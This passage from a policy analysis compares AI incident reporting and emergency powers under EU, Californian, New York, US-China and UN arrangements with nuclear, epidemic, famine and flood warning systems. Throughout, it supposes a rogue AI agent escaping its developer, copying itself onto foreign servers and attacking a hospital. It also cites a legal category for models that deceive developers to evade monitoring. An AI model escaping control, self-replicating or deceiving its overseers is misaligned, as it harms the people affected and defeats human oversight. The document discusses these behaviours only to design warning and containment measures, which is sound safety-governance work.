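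"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which is appropriate because the alert only opens an inquiry. After informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply and gives the panel no appeal if the Commission does nothing.

The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence, because it can't demand documents from a developer itself and has to ask the Commission to do so. If the Commission thought a model was safe and refused, the panel would have to make its case from public information and its members' own research.

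Article 90 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert. The article does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the lack of a public one would be only weak evidence that the panel had found nothing to report.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone them. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, with access that may extend to the source code. It can carry out an evaluation to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert.

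Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that these steps be necessary and appropriate, and doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article could therefore let the Commission request a recall faster than a new safeguard in an emergency. A developer would probably contest that reading in court, and an evaluation would make the Commission's case much stronger.

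Article 94 also gives developers a right to be heard before an authority acts against them. The rule, borrowed from product-safety law, normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment, but the authority can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. Without that exception, the hearing would take at least two weeks, compared with the 12 hours available in the earlier example of an agent copying itself onto rented servers.

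Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. She was largely right about legal authority, but the Act's speed and reach are more doubtful. A recall from the European market does not shut down servers in Texas or retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. These powers also don't clearly extend to a model that a developer uses only internally.

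### When an AI agent attacks computer networks

An AI agent that breaks into computer networks may also trigger the EU's cybersecurity rules, which separate warning from response more explicitly than the AI Act does. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, creates a European Cybersecurity Alert System in one chapter and a Cybersecurity Emergency Mechanism in another.

The alert system is a network of cyber hubs that countries join voluntarily. National hubs collect and analyse information about threats, and groups of at least three countries can set up cross-border hubs to pool it. If a cross-border hub learns of a possible large-scale incident, it must pass the information without undue delay to the EU's networks of national response teams and crisis managers, and through them to the Commission.

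The emergency mechanism pays for help, mainly through the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies under contract to assist with serious incidents. The companies are sent only if a government or one of its response teams asks for them, even when a hub has already issued a warning. Whoever asks must receive an answer within 48 hours.

Although the Act has two organisational structures, it specifies how information passes between them, unlike the proposal by Bollinger and colleagues for a separate AI monitoring body. The Act's weakness is that the government under attack must recognise that it needs help and request it. This requirement is reasonable for an ordinary cyberattack, since governments are unlikely to want uninvited contractors in their networks, but waiting for a request could take too long if an attack spreads through several countries within hours.

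The hubs can describe the attack and the Reserve can help a hospital restore its computers, but neither has any power over the developer of the attacking agent. Only the AI Office could press the developer to withdraw the model. The Cyber Solidarity Act gives the AI Office no particular role, so someone in the Commission would have to realise that a case fell under both laws.

### California and New York

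California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
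- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Of the four categories on the list, only deception is reportable before anyone is hurt, so it is the only one that provides early warning. An agent that escaped and broke into a company's servers without injuring anyone might not be reportable unless it had also deceived its developer.

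The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office, and the largest developers must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly fills a gap in the European rules.

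California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, receives reports under SB 53. It can pass them on to the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but the law gives it no power to suspend a model, inspect a developer or demand changes. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is for failing to report, so it does not help contain a dangerous model that the developer reported on time.

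California's governor has broad powers in a declared state of emergency, and state law lists cyberterrorism among the possible grounds for declaring one. No one has tested whether those powers include ordering a developer to switch off a model. Even if they do, the order would come from general emergency law, and SB 53 has no step that connects a report to the use of that law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to report under it. Large developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to inform a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act's definition of an incident closely follows California's. Its shorter deadline is an improvement on California's, but a developer could still delay its report by taking a long time to determine that an incident has occurred.

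An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have given the state legal grounds to object to the model itself, though it was not an emergency power. The final version dropped the ban and mostly kept the duties to disclose and report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office cannot order a developer to contain an incident.

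At the federal level, the nearest equivalent is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian account of a Reuters story, the companies agreed in early December 2026 that by the end of the month they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, which are supposed to keep models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. An independent board committee is to meet by the same date to review compliance.

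An auditor inside a company could notice trouble before a state office did. But the auditor would normally warn an executive of the same company, and none of the published deadlines is for reporting an incident to the government. The accord therefore adds people who might detect a danger but leaves the decision to act with the developer.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they brief the General Assembly during the year. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

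Members can warn governments that a danger is growing. They can also write about particular events, as they did in a brief on the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform. They have no right to demand data from a company or inspect a model, and governments don't have to answer them. Their reports must not prescribe policy, so members could describe a danger but not tell governments to shut anything down.

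This makes the panel a forecasting body. It could make a warning more credible in countries that distrust American or Chinese intelligence, but its independence may not persuade the United States, which voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

The only AI warning arrangement between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, started as an American proposal. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents that might affect national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported on 21 September that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the proposal in talks just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

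The two governments announced an agreement at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using "SI" for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but kept "AI". Both texts also include plans for a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

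The difference in names may be only political, but it would matter if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems. TechSpot reports that US forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, after a chatbot error led an AI-assisted intelligence report to suggest falsely that the ship was carrying material for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the report. The story relies on unnamed sources, but it shows how an ordinary AI mistake could start a military crisis. The agreement does not settle whether either side would have to report such an incident.

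Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public materials still did not specify who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack.

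Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents would warrant using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

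Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, because an intrusion may be discovered before it does any damage. It would also produce many more alerts, and each might reveal a weakness in an American or Chinese company's security. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, each easier to justify, but most would arrive after the harm. The governments could use both, with technical staff handling intrusions and senior officials handling serious harm, but neither government has published such a plan.

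Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement. Under SB 53, a Californian developer reports to a state office, which may forward the report to Washington but doesn't have to. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials could easily learn about it before the American officials who were supposed to warn them.

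### What has happened since September

Since the announcement, reports about the channel have described plans rather than use. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help them agree on what makes an incident serious. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list such an exchange.

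Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even in writing, a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would not supply the missing rules on when a duty officer should call Beijing.

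No public report has confirmed that the follow-up meeting on AI took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave its date as 27 November. The first meeting, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The governments have not published any procedure for the channel or any sign that they have used it. Their next obvious opportunity is the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

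Putting the dialogue under the trade talks is practical because those officials already meet regularly, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt the work on AI incidents. A channel that technical staff ran day and night would be less exposed to such disputes than one that depended on Bessent and He.

### One incident under several sets of rules

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer in California, disables a hospital's computers in Germany and copies itself onto servers in Shanghai. The hospital would probably have to send the first report. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, the hospital must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, though it might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

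The developer would know more but could have longer to report. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would have two days to inform the AI Office of a serious and irreversible disruption. Otherwise, it would probably have five days to report the cybersecurity breach. In California it would have 24 hours if patients were in imminent danger, or 15 days if someone had already been hurt and the danger had passed. No published rule would require anyone to warn China.

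The developer could stop the agent on its own servers without waiting for an order. Germany could ask for help from the Cybersecurity Reserve. The Commission could request that the model be withdrawn from the European market, but that would not affect the copies in Shanghai. Only Chinese authorities or the company that owned the servers in Shanghai could disconnect those copies. Whether they heard in time would depend on an American official deciding to call.

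The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who is warned | By when | Who can compel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028) | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | The same authority, which must act within 7 days |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | The Commission, with fines for refusal |
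| AI Act, qualified alerts (in force) | AI Office | No deadline | The Commission, if it chooses to act |
| Cyber Solidarity Act (in force) | National response teams, crisis managers and the Commission | Without undue delay | Nobody under this Act; governments can request help and must get an answer within 48 hours |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek penalties |
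| RAISE Act, New York (from 1 January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nobody under this law; the state can seek penalties |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company managers and a board committee | No deadline for incidents | Nobody outside the company |
| UN scientific panel (in operation) | Governments, through reports and briefings | At least once a year | Nobody |
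| US-China channel (announced, with no published rules) | The other government | No deadline | Each government, within its own territory |

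## Evidence from nuclear accidents, epidemics, famine and floods

The AI reporting rules are too new to show whether warnings reach people who act on them in time. Nuclear safety, public health and disaster relief have had comparable arrangements for decades, and all of them at least partly separate the duty to warn from the duty to act. The results range from a famine that followed eleven months of warnings to cash payments that reached families before a flood.

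### Two nuclear treaties and one emergency centre

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Other countries learned of the accident two days later, after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance.

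The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that an accident may physically affect. The duty applies if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if it may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The treaty gives no figure for such an amount, so the country that had the accident, which has the most to hide, is the first to judge whether it must notify others. The duty covers every kind of reactor, but notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons is optional.

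The first message needs to give only the nature, time and place of the accident. The government sends other details, including the "assumed or established cause", as they become available, so it doesn't have to wait for an investigation before reporting the accident. The IAEA must pass the notification on immediately to its members and to other countries at risk. Every party to the treaty must also name a contact point available at all hours.

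The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) allows a country to ask any other party for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. A country that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but it may refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory, while the helpers keep immediate charge of their own staff and equipment.

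Much of the assistance treaty settles matters that could otherwise hold up a rescue team at the border. The requesting country gives foreign staff immunity for acts in the course of their duties, lets their equipment in tax-free and pays the helpers' costs if they want reimbursement. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting country may not sue the helpers for damage they cause and takes responsibility for claims from third parties, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Countries can opt out of some of these rules when they join.

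States must therefore give warning but can choose whether to help. This is a good reason to have two treaties, because a government that would never accept a duty to send engineers abroad, or to admit them, can still accept a duty to notify others of an accident. According to the IAEA, the notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987. The assistance treaty now has 131 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

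The IAEA nevertheless serves both treaties from one office. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre* says the agency had emergency staff from the start but created an integrated centre in 2005 to help countries around the clock. The IAEA's *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* (2020) lists the centre's duties in an emergency, which include notification, assessment, assistance on request, coordination between international organisations and public information. The IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting* describes the secure website through which the centre's staff exchange urgent messages with governments.

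If a government asks for help, the same centre assesses the request, gives initial advice and may send a fact-finding mission, according to the IAEA's *International assistance*. It can also draw on a register of experts and equipment that countries have offered in advance, although the IAEA says that registering them does not oblige a country to send them. The legal duties to warn and to assist are separate, but the same people relay the warning and arrange the help. They have no power to order a reactor shut down or to enter a country uninvited.

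### The first hours at Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 heavily strained this system. The table combines times from an IAEA (2011) account with those of the Japanese response, all in local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | Earthquake |
| 15:36 | Tsunami floods the plant |
| 15:42 | The plant's operator tells Japanese officials that it has lost power; the IAEA activates its emergency system |
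| 16:21 | The IAEA reaches the Japanese nuclear regulator |
| 16:45 | The operator reports that it cannot inject cooling water |
| 16:48 | The IAEA offers assistance |
| 17:06 | The IAEA publishes its first message to other countries |
| 19:03 | The Japanese government declares a nuclear emergency |

The IAEA's own seismic safety centre reported the earthquake and the possible danger to four nuclear plants, so the agency did not have to wait for Japan. The duty staff already had the regulator's contact details and were speaking to it 39 minutes after activating the system. The operator was also quick, sending its first notice six minutes after the flood. The longest delay was in decision-making, as two hours and 18 minutes passed between the operator's report on cooling water and the declaration that Japanese law required in such a case. The IAEA sent its first message almost two hours before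 that declaration.

Japan never invoked the assistance treaty, and it gave information under the optional clause of the notification treaty rather than the compulsory one. The IAEA used its emergency arrangements anyway. It received offers of help from 22 countries and the European Commission, passed them to the Japanese government, and sent a radiation monitoring team. Communication was still difficult a week later, when the IAEA stationed liaison officers in Tokyo to improve contact with the regulator.

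This account supports having one centre for both tasks, since the staff who relayed the first alert could offer help within about an hour. But the account is the IAEA's own, and it records when messages left Vienna, not whether they changed what anyone did. The centre also could not speed up the slowest step, which took place inside the Japanese government.

### Notifying an outbreak and declaring an emergency

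The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties, separate a country's warning from the declaration of an international emergency. A country must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours of learning about it. If the event might amount to an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

Officials decide whether to notify by asking four questions:

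- Is the event's effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. The questions leave room for judgement, but a duty officer can answer them on the first day, which is probably not true of the nuclear treaty's test. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as the press or foreign laboratories, and ask the country to confirm them. The country has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

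WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting a committee of outside experts. The country where the outbreak began can give its views but has no veto. A declaration allows the director-general to recommend measures, such as screening travellers, but governments do not have to follow them. Since September 2025, the regulations have also included a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but WHO still cannot compel anyone to act.

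The design partly protects the warning from politics. A country can report an odd cluster of pneumonia without claiming that the world is in danger, and someone else takes the blame if an emergency is declared too early. But the design cannot help when doctors fail to recognize the disease. In the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, doctors misdiagnosed the disease for months, and even after they identified it, a coordinated response did not start immediately. More than 11,000 people died, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

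### Forty-one outbreaks timed against 7-1-7

Public health specialists proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021 to identify where such delays arise. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. The actions include sending an investigation team, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting infection control in clinics and setting up a body to coordinate the response.

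*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Government officials reconstructed the dates from outbreak reports and listed what had slowed or helped them at each stage.

| Stage | Target | Median (range) | Events that met the target |
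|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days (0 to 157) | 22 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days (0 to 24) | 29 (71%) |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days (0 to 72) | 20 (49%) |
| All three | | | 11 (27%) |

Only about one event in four met all three targets, although the medians look respectable. Notification was the strongest stage. Responders began at least one action within a day of hearing about the outbreak in 33 of the 41 events, but they completed the full set on time in only 20. A rule that measured only how quickly a response began would have missed most of the failures to finish on time.

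The causes of delay differed by stage. At the detection stage, the most common obstacle was that health workers did not recognise or suspect the disease (12 of the 41 obstacles that officials named for that stage). At the notification stage, the most common obstacle was that whoever had detected the event did not tell the relevant authority (7 of 32). At the response stage, the most common obstacle was a lack of money or other resources that responders could use immediately (9 of 56), followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of medicines, vaccines or protective equipment (7 each).

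Bochner and colleagues also cite a study from Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median time to respond from 6 days to 2. Faster alerts could not have saved as much time in most of the 41 events, because the alert usually arrived on the day of detection.

Results varied by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases or the 5 outbreaks spread through food or water did. The types of outbreak with the longest delays in notification and response often needed cooperation between several sectors, or between several units within one health ministry. Dividing work within a single organisation can therefore cause delays too, and merging an AI monitor with an emergency team under one director would not by itself remove the handoff between them.

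Officials chose events for which they had data, rather than a random sample, and judged their own work, so the percentages may not reflect how these countries perform in general. The study measured speed but did not test whether faster responses saved lives, which Bochner and colleagues propose to examine next. In a commentary, WHO staff welcomed the approach as a complement to their own reviews of outbreaks (Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), in *7-1-7*). WHO has since made the target part of its general programme of work.

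A newer study from South Sudan, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, found that 44% of 18 outbreaks met all three targets. Nine of the 18 occurred before the country adopted 7-1-7, and they were the only ones of the 25 outbreaks in that period with usable dates. All 9 outbreaks after adoption had usable dates, so the clearest improvement was in record-keeping, which is needed to identify which stage was slow.

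### Somalia: eleven months of warnings

Somalia in 2010 and 2011 is the best-known case of a response failing even though the warning worked. Two services watched for food shortages there: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US government's aid agency, and a unit run by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO).

In August 2010, FEWS NET predicted poor rains and warned that herding families in southern and central Somalia would probably become "extremely food insecure" where little aid was expected. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes these early messages. FEWS NET and a second warning service kept warning over the following months and issued a specific famine warning in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared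 famine in parts of southern Somalia in July. DW reported that the first plane with food aid landed in Mogadishu late that month, after weeks of wrangling over pledges and access, carrying ten tons of supplies for 3,500 children.

About 258,000 people probably died in Somalia, half of them under five. IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) traces the estimate to a 2013 study that FAO and FEWS NET commissioned. The study counted deaths from October 2010 onwards, so people were dying well before anyone declared a famine.

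The declaration was bound to come late because the UN and its partners define famine as a situation in which at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 people in every 10,000 are dying each day. In an area with a million inhabitants, the death threshold is 200 people a day. This definition makes a famine declaration credible, but donors who wait for one respond too late.

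Donors largely waited for the famine declaration. *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* describes both access and funding as extremely constrained until then. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the affected area, and anti-terrorism laws exposed aid organisations to legal risk if the group obtained their supplies. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, a summary of published research, lists five things that a timely response needed but lacked: presence on the ground, access, enough money, the capacity to operate, and legal protection for aid work.

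None of the five missing conditions was a lack of information, and a 2012 Chatham House report found that the humanitarian system "remained dormant" while warnings accumulated for a year. More persuasive warnings might still have helped a little. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why doesn't predicting African famines prevent them?* quotes a March 2011 FEWS NET report as saying that a poor season "could result in a major crisis" and that the areas needed "especially close monitoring", which a busy official could easily have read as advice to wait.

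Having separate organisations for warning and response was not the main obstacle either. FAO, which ran one of the warning services, was itself an aid agency. The US government funded the other, and its own anti-terrorism law was among those that discouraged aid. Both could detect a crisis and had the means to respond, but neither had a rule that a warning of a certain severity would release money or suspend a legal restriction. FEWS NET concluded that preventable emergencies would probably continue as long as nobody had an incentive to act early.

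### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

Aid agencies tried to supply such a rule in Bangladesh with a method they call anticipatory action. They choose a forecast threshold, a set of measures and a source of money in advance, so that reaching the threshold releases the money. There, a forecast about ten days ahead started the preparations, and a second, about five days ahead, started the payments.

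In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding along the Jamuna river reached the threshold for releasing aid. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used money from a UN emergency fund to send about $53 by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households. The payments did not require a donor conference or a minister's agreement that the flood was coming.

In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) compared households that received the payments with similar households in the flood area that had received nothing, largely because the agency could not enrol everyone for mobile payments in time. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children in recipient households were eating better, and the households had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on costly terms. The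 effects were generally modest, as one would expect from a single payment of $53.

The evidence here is stronger than in the other cases because it includes people who faced the same flood without the payment. But the payments were not randomised, so the families the agency could enrol quickly may have differed from the rest, for example by being more used to mobile banking. The main comparison is also between cash and no cash, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from paying early.

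A trigger of this kind is easiest to accept when a false alarm does little damage. If the flood had not come, poor families would still have had $53 they could use. In the cost-loss model, the cost of acting unnecessarily was small, so the agencies could act on a forecast that was far from certain.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In all these cases, governments had settled some of the rules before the emergency. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to treaties. They argue that binding international AI rules are close to impossible at present because the United States has no incentive to constrain its own companies through an international agreement, China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential models, and private firms have far more money and expertise than their regulators. A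 crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. The opportunity would pass as attention moved elsewhere, so they want governments to have drafts ready.

Countries would have to settle the core of such an "off-the-shelf" agreement in advance, including the main obligations and the wording. Other parts would be modular, so that negotiators could pick those that suited the crisis. Existing bodies would have to be able to enforce the agreement. The paper's model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft of the amendment had been ready for years.

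Wilkinson and colleagues examine three crises, which they chose for their different kinds of response:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** All major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the powers to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to strengthen oversight and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.
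- **The WannaCry attack of 2017.** Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.
- **The COVID-19 pandemic.** WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but countries then went their own ways. Disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines prevented a common response.

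Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had published a fix for the software flaw it exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. During the attack, some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a domain name. No plan would have listed him as a responder, so an AI emergency centre should be able to hear from outsiders quickly and act on what they find.

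Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its harm is undeniable, all major powers suffer, the relevant experts are trusted and coordinating institutions already exist. These conditions are plausible, but they were derived from the same three crises they are meant to explain. Testing them would require a larger set of crises, including some that led to no lasting rules.

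The Kigali Amendment supports drafting early but not waiting for a crisis, because the draft became useful when political positions aligned, without any sudden disaster. Chernobyl, which the paper mentions only briefly, fits its argument better. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the explosion, and the IAEA was already developing guidelines for mutual emergency assistance, according to the preamble to the assistance treaty. But the speed led to weaker treaties, which let each country judge when an accident was serious enough to report and made help voluntary. A prepared text can save governments months of drafting, but it doesn't remove the disagreements that kept them from signing it before.

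The paper proposes joining the two functions at national level by giving AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response, instead of limiting them to advising and monitoring. It also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the institutes of allied countries. The IAEA's centre is a reasonable precedent for these teams, as long as they come by invitation. A mandate to restrict a company's model would be harder to reconcile with the institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill.

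### Which lessons carry over to AI

| Case | Who warned | Who decided | Who acted | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | Plant operator and the IAEA | Japanese government | Plant operator and Japanese authorities, with some foreign help | Declaring the emergency |
| 41 outbreaks, 2018–22 | Health workers | Health authorities | Local and national health services | Detection and completing the response |
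| Somalia, 2010–11 | FEWS NET and the FAO unit | Donor governments and the UN | Aid agencies | Releasing money and gaining access |
| Bangladesh, 2020 | Forecasters | Nobody on the day, because the agencies had fixed the threshold | World Food Programme | Enrolling recipients |

Which of these responses were fast is better predicted by whether someone had agreed beforehand what the warning would trigger and who would pay. Institutional separation does not predict it. The warning led straight to action in Bangladesh, where the forecasters and the aid agency were separate organisations, but not in Somalia, where the same institutions were involved in both tasks. Four cases can't establish a general rule, but the Nigerian fund is further evidence for it.

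**Speed.** The time limits used in other fields do not suit AI. A response that met every part of the 7-1-7 target could take 15 days, whereas within hours an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers might have spread too far to recall. Timing each stage separately would still be useful, since the stages together have to fit inside the intervention window. An AI regulator could record when an incident began, when someone noticed it, when the regulator heard and when each protective measure was complete. The Japanese operator's first notice took six minutes, so reporting within minutes is possible in an industry that has trained for it, but most of the legal deadlines for AI are in days.

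The Bangladeshi method is the more useful precedent when even a delay of minutes is too long, at least for low-disruption, reversible measures such as suspending one agent's network access.

**Disputed attribution.** The nuclear treaty lets states report an assumed cause, and the health regulations require a report before anyone is sure what the disease is. An AI alert could likewise describe the behaviour and the affected systems without saying whether a faulty model or a human attacker was responsible. The argument over COVID-19 shows the danger of making the first response depend on settling who is to blame.

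However, responders cannot postpone the question of cause indefinitely. Doctors can isolate a patient without knowing where a virus came from, but shutting down an AI model will not stop a computer intrusion if the intruder is a person with a stolen password. As with accidents and adversarial systems, the first measure should work for either cause, as disconnecting the affected machines would.

People independent of the party at fault can detect radiation, disease and drought, but they cannot see an AI company's internal logs. Swedish workers detected radiation from Chernobyl, and 37 countries other than Japan eventually sent the IAEA radiation readings after Fukushima. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that third parties monitor models through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch market behaviour, but accept that this would give only a partial view. It would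 not cover a model that the company was still testing internally.

The notification treaty also relies on countries that already require plant operators to report. An AI equivalent would need the same domestic reporting requirement, as Paul Triolo pointed out about the US-China channel.

The assistance treaty applies less well to AI. It assumes that the country with the accident wants help and that the danger is in one place. Both would be true if a rogue agent had disabled a hospital and the government needed engineers, but the first would be false if a government was protecting a profitable or militarily useful model, and the second if copies were running in a dozen countries. The treaty's clauses on costs, liability and confidentiality are still worth copying, since foreign engineers would be reluctant to work on a hospital's network if they could be sued for breaking it.

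**Few past events.** Forecasters can check a flood trigger against decades of river records, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Even the flood records prove less than one might expect. A flood of a size that occurs about once in five years would appear roughly six times in 30 years of data. Suppose that a trigger would have caught all six. If m is the share of such floods that it misses in the long run, the chance of six successes in a row is (1 − m)^6. That chance falls to 5% when

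m = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%

A trigger with a perfect record over 30 years could still miss more than a third of future floods, and the record would not be very surprising. AI has had no past catastrophes, so a similar calculation for an AI trigger would put no upper limit on the share it would miss.

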